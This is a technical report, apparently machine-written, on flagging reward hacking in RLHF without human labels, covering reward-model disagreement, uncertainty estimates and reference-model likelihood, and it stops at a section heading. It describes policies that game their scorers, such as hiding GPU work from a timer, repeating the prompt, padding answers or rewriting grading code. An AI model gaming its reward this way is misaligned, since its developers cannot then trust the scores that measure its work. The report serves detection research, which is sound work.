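# Flagging reward exploits in language-model outputs without human labels

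## Reward exploits, and what a flag without human labels is

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want, and it contains errors. A reward exploit is a response that gets a high proxy reward because of such an error, not because the response is good. Much of the literature calls this behavior reward hacking. A flag is a yes-or-no mark that a response is probably an exploit. This report covers flags that don't require a person to read the response.

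An early OpenAI project produced a clear example of each kind of high scorer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned score that predicted which summaries people would prefer. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. A policy (the model under training) that the team had deliberately over-trained to maximize the score summarized it as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, used the same template and repeated the same misspellings.

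Another post came from a teenager unsure whether the classmate he had been seeing considered them a couple. A policy trained by the same general method, to optimize a learned score, wrote a two-sentence summary that human raters rated higher than the poster's own, which was the kind of text the policy had first learned to imitate. The policy's summary got 7 out of 7 overall and for accuracy, coherence and coverage, while the poster's got 6 overall and only 4 for accuracy.

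Real and fake gains also appear together when the score comes from a timer. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for rewriting graphics-processor programs to run faster. In an early version, 82 of 250 rewritten programs moved work onto a parallel queue that the timer did not cover, and the resulting overall speedup of 18 times was entirely artificial. But on one task, the model replaced a full matrix multiplication with element-wise operations, which made the program 64 times faster. This real gain was larger than the fake one, so treating large rewards as suspect would have penalized the better program more. One of the team's countermeasures, clipping unusually high rewards, treats real and fake gains alike, but the problem is to tell them apart without asking a person.

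### Where the score comes from

Most learned rewards start from preference pairs. A person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example where the prompt asks for the name of South Africa's president. One model named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa but added that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer.

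A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of zero to a 50% chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so a raw score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

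These models make many mistakes even on familiar text. The 3-billion-parameter reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained picked the human-preferred summary about 71% of the time. The labels are noisy too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the score. An unrestrained policy soon drifts out of distribution, that is, into text unlike the data on which the reward model learned. Developers therefore charge it for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. In the version Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize is

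$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the charge goes by the name of KL penalty. It takes no account of quality. Two responses with the same probability ratio cost the same, even if one is an excellent answer and the other is gibberish. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers want the policy to leave the reference model behind wherever the improvement is real.

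In best-of-N sampling, instead of training the model, the developer draws N responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This also shifts the output distribution, by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and the bound is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Overoptimization and the gold-model method

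Under either method, the proxy reward tends to keep rising after quality stops improving, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and had people compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The gymnastics summary comes from a heavily optimized policy.

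Tracing such a curve with human raters takes many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Much of the later experimental work on exploits builds on this method. More generally, a gold preference is whatever judgment a study takes as true, whether from people, a stronger reward model or a trusted judge.

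The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ governs the early climb and $b$ the later decline, with separate values for each method. In the best-of-N formula the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. The team chose that formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so it made a real advance prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

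In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty eliminated overoptimization of single reward models but significantly reduced performance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to failures out of distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model extends that trend to lengths where it no longer holds, and the policy learns to write answers that long. Random error is a poor explanation for the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold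 score on average, though by less than the proxy suggests.

Other teams have found the same curve under different conditions. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons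 to a million raises the data-limited ceiling by only about 40%.

An obvious weakness of the method is that the gold model is also a reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard in one set of experiments. In another, they trained a policy to attack the same model and found that the model could give high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle. Gold-model results are good evidence about how proxies fail relative to a stronger judge, but weaker evidence about what people would say, particularly where the proxy and gold model make the same mistakes.

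### Flags and their errors

Definitions of an exploit vary a little, often over whether intent matters. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) counts any behavior that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, from padding an answer with words to rewriting the code that grades it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, tries flagging programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Some of the flagged programs were honest attempts that did not generalize, and the benchmark counts those as false alarms because its subject is cheating. Someone concerned with the reward would count any wrong program that gets full marks as an exploit, whether or not it was an attempt to cheat.

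Any flag sorts high-scoring responses into four cells. (A poor response with a low score belongs in none of them, since the reward has already marked it down.)

| | Exploit | Genuinely good response |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | A: caught exploit | B: false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | C: missed exploit | D: correctly left alone |

The false positive rate is B/(B+D), the share of good responses that get flagged. Precision is A/(A+B), the share of flagged responses that are exploits, and it changes with how common exploits are. Recall is A/(A+C), the share of exploits that get flagged. In the Reddit example, a flag on the garbled gymnastics summary belongs in cell A and a flag on the 7-out-of-7 summary in cell B. Cell B matters especially because a flag that lands mostly on unusually good responses removes the improvements that reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

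A single accuracy figure can hide a high false positive rate. Quan and colleagues tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 responses, using the same decision threshold for all. The false positive rate, the share of clean responses wrongly flagged, ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano still classified 75% of all responses correctly.

Judging a response is also different from judging a training run. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, so it was clearly overoptimized. Yet on test prompts, only about 8% of its attempts had a higher proxy score and a lower gold score than an ordinary response. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so throwing out everything from that policy would have been a mistake. Similarly, Eisenstein and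 colleagues saw the share of answers in list format rise from roughly 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training. That rise is strong evidence that something happened during training, but it barely suggests that any particular list is an exploit.

### In what sense the signals are label-free

Four kinds of signal can raise a flag. Several reward models can score the same response, and wide disagreement among them suggests that at least one is wrong. The reference model may assign the response a very low probability, which means it would rarely write such text. The reward model's internal features may differ from those it computes for ordinary responses. A program, or a language model acting as judge, can apply written rules to check for padding, repetition, odd formatting or tampering with tests.

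None of these requires a new human judgment on the policy's outputs, which is all "label-free" means here. They still depend on a good deal of earlier human work. Reward models learn from old preference pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours to collect theirs. Reference models usually learn from human demonstrations, and people write the rules. But nobody has to read the new responses that the policy produces at every training step. Measuring the flag's false positive rate still requires gold preferences on at least a sample of responses.

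Bukharin and colleagues flagged responses that one reward model scored high and another scored low. They paired each with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the reward model's training data without paying an annotator. If the flagged response was actually better, the pair trains the reward model to prefer the worse response.

Besides retraining the reward model in this way, developers can discard a flagged response or send it to a person for review. They can also lower its reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes setting the reward to zero for programs that passed their tests by cheating, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty. Finally, developers can count flags over time to decide when to stop a run.

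## Disagreement among reward models

Two reward models trained on the same preferences usually agree on text similar to their training data. On unfamiliar text, both models extrapolate, and small differences in training can make their scores diverge. Training a language model against one reward model favors responses that the reward model scores too highly, so a much lower score from another reward model is a reason to suspect an exploit.

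### Computing the flag

Developers start by training $K$ reward models that differ in their random seed, their share of the preference data or the language model underneath. They rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a model with a wide scale doesn't dominate. The disagreement about a response is the standard deviation of its $K$ scores:

$$U(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

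where $\bar r$ is their average. With two models, $U$ is half the gap between the scores.

How large a value has to be before it means anything depends on the models. Developers therefore compute $U$ for many reference-model responses and convert each new value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the reference average. In the method that Bukharin and colleagues call Adv-RM, a response counts as a probable exploit if

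$$r_1(x,y) > T(x)\quad\text{and}\quad z\big(U(x,y)\big) > 1.96$$

Here $r_1$ is the target model, whose score the policy is maximizing, and $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to reference responses to the same prompt. The condition on $r_1$ excludes responses that already get low scores from it. If the reference values follow a normal distribution, 2.5% of them lie above 1.96, so the rule flags at most about that share of the reference model's own responses. The false positive rate on a trained policy's good responses could be much higher, because those responses may be quite different from the reference model's.

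In an invented example, three reward models score responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Suppose $T(x)$ is 0.2 and $U$ averages 0.32 on reference responses, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

| Response | Target model | Second model | Third model | $U$ | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct answer | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.16 | −0.9 |
| Correct answer, then the question repeated five times | 1.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 1.63 | 7.7 |
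| Unusually thorough, correct answer | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 2.3 |

The rule correctly flags the repetitive answer, but it also flags the thorough one, which all three models score far above average; their scores differ only in how far above. Bukharin and colleagues foresaw this problem. They used two models and replaced the standard deviation in the rule with a weighted difference, $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, trying values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the three answers in the example get −7.9, 25.6 and −13.0. If the two models' scores on reference responses have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of about 9.2 on those responses. The z-scores are then −0.9, 2.8 and −1.4, so the rule flags only the repetitive answer.

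With this weighting, a response is generally flagged only if the second model scores it very low. In the example, a response with a target score of 1.6 is flagged only if its second score is below about −1.65, which is roughly the lowest 5% of reference responses. This avoids flagging good answers that both models score well but by different amounts, but it misses any exploit that the second model rates as mediocre.

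The weighting mattered when Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to search for exploits. A larger reward model supplied the gold scores, and an attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above the reference average while the gold score fell more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. About 93% of attacks succeeded with the full method, 73% without the final filter on z-scores and 16% with equal weights on the two models. Because the policy was trained to find exploits, these percentages can't be used to estimate the flag's precision during ordinary training.

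Rescaling each model's scores overall does not remove the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry fit allows for each prompt, which can create false disagreement. If one model adds 2 points on the wine-stain prompt, the models appear to disagree about every answer to it. Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of this freedom by adding a small penalty to the training loss, $\eta\,(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ with $\eta = 0.01$, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Developers whose reward models are already trained could instead subtract from each score the model's average over several reference responses to the same prompt.

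### When disagreement tracks quality

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement predicts quality. Using the gold-model method, they trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the random seed for data order. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. The target model's scores were similar in both sets, so a difference in proxy reward doesn't explain the gap.

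Squaring the correlations shows how far apart the two cases are. Disagreement accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in gold score among ordinary responses, and for about half of it among the outliers. (The paper writes the plain spread and the lopsided difference with the same symbol, which leaves some doubt about which one the correlations describe. The near-zero figure fits the plain spread better. The lopsided difference is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed, and that score ought to have some relation to quality even on ordinary responses.)

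Developers can use disagreement as a continuous penalty or apply a threshold. A continuous penalty gives the policy a reward of $r - \gamma U$ for every response, where $U$ is the disagreement. Suppose two equally good SFT-like answers have disagreements of 0.2 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty makes their rewards differ by 0.3, and the policy learns from that difference even though it doesn't reflect quality. A threshold leaves both answers alone and acts only on extreme values, where disagreement does carry information. Bukharin and colleagues also conclude that high disagreement is useful for finding bad responses, but that penalizing all disagreement may add noise to training. An earlier result from Eisenstein and colleagues is consistent with this. When they selected the best of 64 summaries with five 3-billion-parameter reward models, subtracting the standard deviation from the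 mean score changed the win rate over SFT summaries from 90.0% to 89.5%.

The experiment supports having a threshold, but not the value of 1.96, which is a statistical convention. It compared two very different groups of responses and didn't find the level of disagreement that starts to predict quality. The attacking policy had also learned to lower the second model's score, so its outputs were selected for flaws that the second model could detect. An ordinary policy maximizes only the target score and may well find exploits that the second model also scores highly.

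### How independent the reward models are

Disagreement among reward models can reveal an error only if at least one of them doesn't make it. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the models differ in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The models' accuracies on held-out preference pairs typically varied by less than one percentage point.

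The reward models were much less alike when choosing among a policy's outputs. With 16 candidate summaries per post, two of the largest reward models picked the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't. With 64 candidates, the figures fell to 43% and 26%.

The scores of the winning summaries show how an optimizer benefits from one model's errors. Going from a random summary to the best of 64 raised the score by 2.21 points under the reward model used for selection, 1.96 under models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.68 under models with different pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining, and less than half of that discrepancy showed up under models with the same pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's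 outputs became less correlated as training went on, particularly under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

The ensemble that takes the least compute to train, several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, is therefore also the least sensitive. In best-of-64 summarization, it performed worse than an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. Averaging five models gave an 87.3% win rate over SFT summaries with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with different pretraining seeds, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have inflated all three win rates. A language model that had never seen the preference data also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

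Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times, but they can compare reward models from different sources. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked two strong public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, they used a separately trained 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model for comparison. They found that the Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to responses without punctuation. Attacks found on the 70-billion-parameter model didn't work on the larger Nemotron model, even though both came from NVIDIA. Human raters confirmed most of the attacks on these models.

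### Errors that every model shares

Some exploits receive high scores from every member of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five such cases. In one, list-format answers became more common after training, even when the reward was the average of models with different pretraining seeds. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be false. In each case, the individual reward models had much the same weakness as the ensemble.

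The preference data help explain some of these failures. Raters slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more from the source, so every reward model learned the same mild tendency and extended it in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but understate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy into that region.

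Using different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems without an answer key. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. One judge was the model in training, and the others were frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average reward kept rising. The experiment didn't test a disagreement flag, so it's unclear whether the four scores had diverged by then.

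In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical account of what disagreement can detect. Write each model's score as true quality $q$, plus an error $c$ that all the models share, plus an error $u_k$ of its own:

$$r_k = q + c + u_k$$

If these errors are independent of one another and the models' own errors have equal variance, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{K},\qquad \mathbb{E}[U^2] = \frac{K-1}{K}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

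Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error $c$, which appears in full in the left-hand formula. Because $c$ is absent from the right-hand formula, measuring disagreement doesn't detect it either. Large individual errors, by contrast, produce a lot of disagreement even when the average score is fairly accurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that finding an error shared by all the reward models takes either outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. The scores alone cannot reveal it, because if a response were 1 point worse and every model overrated it by 1 point more, the scores would be the same. A single stronger judge is imperfect evidence, because its random errors look just like an error that all the reward models share. Two judges with independent errors would avoid this problem, and Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing a language model with an exact program-based check.

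Adding similar models also brings rapidly diminishing returns. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the models' errors, averaging $K$ of them reduces error as much as averaging

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth about 1.7 independent ones and 20 are worth about 1.9. The limit is 2, however many more the developer trains.

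### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 192 for the policy. A second reward model is therefore practical to train, but each additional one takes up memory and has to score every response during policy training. Several methods instead try to estimate uncertainty from a single model.

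The simplest method is dropout, in which the developer runs one reward model many times, switching off a different random set of its internal units each time, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. But the runs share nearly all their weights, and Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to understate uncertainty far from the training data, as ensembles do.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last layer. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$. The final score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the preference data determine the weights well only for combinations of features that occur often. The uncertainty estimate is

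$$U_{\text{last}}(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)},\qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible and $b$ sets the overall scale. Suppose one feature has a total squared value of 10,000 in the training data and an unrelated feature has a total of 100. Ignoring $\lambda$, a response with one unit of the common feature gets an uncertainty of $0.01b$, and a response with one unit of the rare feature gets $0.1b$. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once, so each new response costs very little. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula as part of a bound on the reward model's error, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

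They tested the estimate during reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, a setting that encourages overoptimization. Every ten steps, they compared the uncertainty of the policy's outputs with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Two ensembles of three reward models served as comparisons. The correlations across the training run were:

| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic dialogue data | Reddit summaries |
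|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Five small models didn't fix the failure on Reddit summaries, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward models may matter more than their number. The correlations near 1 don't contradict the −0.05 that Bukharin and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues followed a policy as it drifted, and uncertainty and reward error both rose over time. Two quantities that rise together correlate strongly even if uncertainty is useless for picking out the bad responses at any one step. The result is good evidence that last-layer uncertainty can warn of trouble in a training run, but much weaker evidence that it can flag single responses.

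A Laplace approximation gives almost the same formula. The developer finds the best-fitting weights for the final layer and uses a normal distribution to describe the other weights that fit the data nearly as well. The uncertainty is the spread of scores under that distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) examines, the matrix sums the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. A feature that occurs in every training response but never differs within a pair therefore counts as unknown, which makes sense because the comparisons contain no information about its value.

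*RewardUQ* compares the Laplace method with three others: 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model, eight lightweight fine-tuned copies of a model, and dropout with 20 runs. The experiments used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Each method gave every response a score and a range around it, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses didn't overlap. The study's main measure rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. For a model with 80% accuracy, a confident mistake lowers it about 2.3 times as much as a confident correct prediction raises it.

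The Laplace method did best in most settings but trailed the 20 small networks on one dataset. Both methods leave the underlying language model frozen, and the choice of that model mattered more than the choice of method. Both did much better with a model that had already learned from 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose one. Calibration differed little between methods, with predicted preference probabilities typically within an average of 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies. But RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, and *RewardUQ* didn't test any of the methods on the outputs of a policy trained against the reward.

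In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an uncertainty range using held-out data. Their reward model predicts a distribution of possible ratings for each response. They use a held-out fifth of the training data to find how much of that distribution a range must include to contain the true rating 90% of the time. The width of this range for a new response measures the model's uncertainty about it. This method needs numerical ratings, whereas the others in this section can work from pairwise preferences.

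Pan and colleagues compared methods by keeping the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measuring the mean squared error between the predicted and true ratings. The table gives this error for some of the methods they tried. Lower is better, but the rating scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
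|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Standard conformal quantile method | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Every uncertainty estimate beat a random choice, and the new method had the lowest error on all three datasets. Some of the improvement may come from choosing easier responses. On HelpSteer, dropout cut the squared error by more than a quarter, but the model explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings (36.9%, up from 35.7%). The ratings in the half that dropout marked as certain must therefore have varied less, which makes small errors easier to achieve. The methods also differ in how they predict the rating itself, so the table doesn't isolate the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

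The 90% guarantee holds only if new responses are statistically similar to the held-out ones. Optimization moves a policy's responses steadily away from them, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the ranges unreliable. They designed the method for use during reinforcement learning, but their published experiments all use fixed datasets.

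## Low likelihood under the reference model

Measuring disagreement takes at least one extra reward model, but developers who use a KL penalty already have another source of evidence, the reference model. A response that the reference model would almost never generate may also be unlike the reward model's training data. Running the response through the reference model once gives the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word).

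### Total and per-token likelihood

A language model writes a response $y$ one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole response is a sum over its tokens:

$$L(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. No term can be positive, so the total falls as the response gets longer. Suppose a 20-token answer averages −1.0 per token, for a total of −20, and a 400-token answer averages −0.5, for a total of −200. A rule that flags totals below −100 flags the long answer, even though its tokens are more predictable on average. At −0.5 per token, the rule flags every answer longer than 200 tokens.

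Dividing by length gives the per-token log-likelihood:

$$\ell(x,y)=\frac{L(x,y)}{|y|}$$

Many papers instead report perplexity, $e^{-\ell}$, which is higher for less likely text. The short answer has a perplexity of 2.7 and the long one 1.6.

The choice between total and per-token log-likelihood matters because exploits can be short. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a reward that it learned to exploit. Its average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and the per-token log-likelihood fell from −1.50 to −5.91. Multiplying the averages gives totals of roughly −730 and −900, a change of about a quarter, while the per-token figure nearly quadrupled in size.

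The average has weaknesses too. It can hide a short, bizarre passage in a long answer. If five tokens of a 400-token answer have a log-probability of −12 and the rest −0.5, the average is −0.64, only slightly below −0.5. Dividing by length also doesn't remove every effect of length, because later tokens are usually easier to predict once the earlier text has narrowed down what can follow.

### Why the log ratio restates the reward

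Likelihood under the reference model measures how unusual a response is. The KL penalty instead uses the log ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which compares the policy with the reference model and measures how much training has promoted the response. A strange response with a log-likelihood of −300 under both models has a log ratio of 0. A stock phrase whose log-likelihood rises from −10 under the reference model to −2 under the policy has a log ratio of 8.

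A large log ratio might seem a natural sign of an exploit, since the policy has learned to write something that the reference model wouldn't. But at the optimum of KL-regularized training, the log ratio contains nothing that the proxy reward doesn't. For one prompt, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to the reward:

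$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Taking logarithms of its definition gives

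$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

For a given prompt, $\log Z(x)$ is constant. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and $\log Z(x)=2$, and two answers both have a proxy reward of 3. That reward is correct for one answer, but the other should get only 1 and gets 2 more because of an error in the reward model. Both have a log ratio of 4 (training has made each about 55 times as likely as before), so any threshold on the log ratio flags both or neither.

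The result assumes a policy that can represent any distribution and has reached the exact optimum, and it compares responses to the same prompt. $\log Z(x)$ varies across prompts, so whether a response crosses a single threshold depends partly on its prompt. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the log ratio then departs from $r/\beta$ by an amount that depends on how far training has promoted each response. Nothing in the derivation makes this departure larger for exploits. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) also note in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that a policy trained toward this kind of objective has an implied reward, which can be computed from its log ratios. Away from the optimum, the log ratio restates this implied reward rather than $r$.

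The likelihood under the reference model adds information beyond the reward, because two responses with the same reward can have very different likelihoods. Tan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this information concerns quality. They prove that in a large sample from the optimal policy, the average reference log-likelihood plus the average of $r/\beta$ is close to a constant. Changing the sampling settings moves the output along a line on which higher reward goes with lower likelihood, a trade-off they observed in openly available models. If the reward is accurate, the less likely batches are the better ones.

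### The likelihood trap

The most direct evidence on how likelihood relates to quality comes from human ratings in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations of short prompts on a five-point scale. The continuations and their likelihoods came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Average quality rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58, or about −1.9 per token for the 30-token continuations, then fell as likelihood increased further. Zhang and colleagues called this decline the likelihood trap.

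Examples from both sides of the peak show what went wrong. One prompt complained about a company's phone menu.

| Continuation of the phone-menu prompt | Total log-likelihood | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled names and letters | −229 | −7.6 |
| A sensible sentence about leaving a message | −86 | −2.9 |
| The prompt's own sentence repeated | −23 | −0.8 |

A low-likelihood flag would catch the garbled text but pass the repetition, which has the highest likelihood of the three. Repetition is a real exploit, as the attacks on the Skywork reward model showed. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples had likelihoods above the peak, but training could push a policy's outputs into that range. A developer who uses likelihood as a flag therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

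The ratings are weaker evidence for the lower limit than they appear. GPT-2's least likely continuations were failures of random sampling, but an optimized policy can produce unlikely text for other reasons, such as having found a better answer. Each plotted rating is also an average over five continuations with similar likelihoods, so the plot shows a trend but not the share of unlikely continuations that were good.

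### Which prompt to condition on

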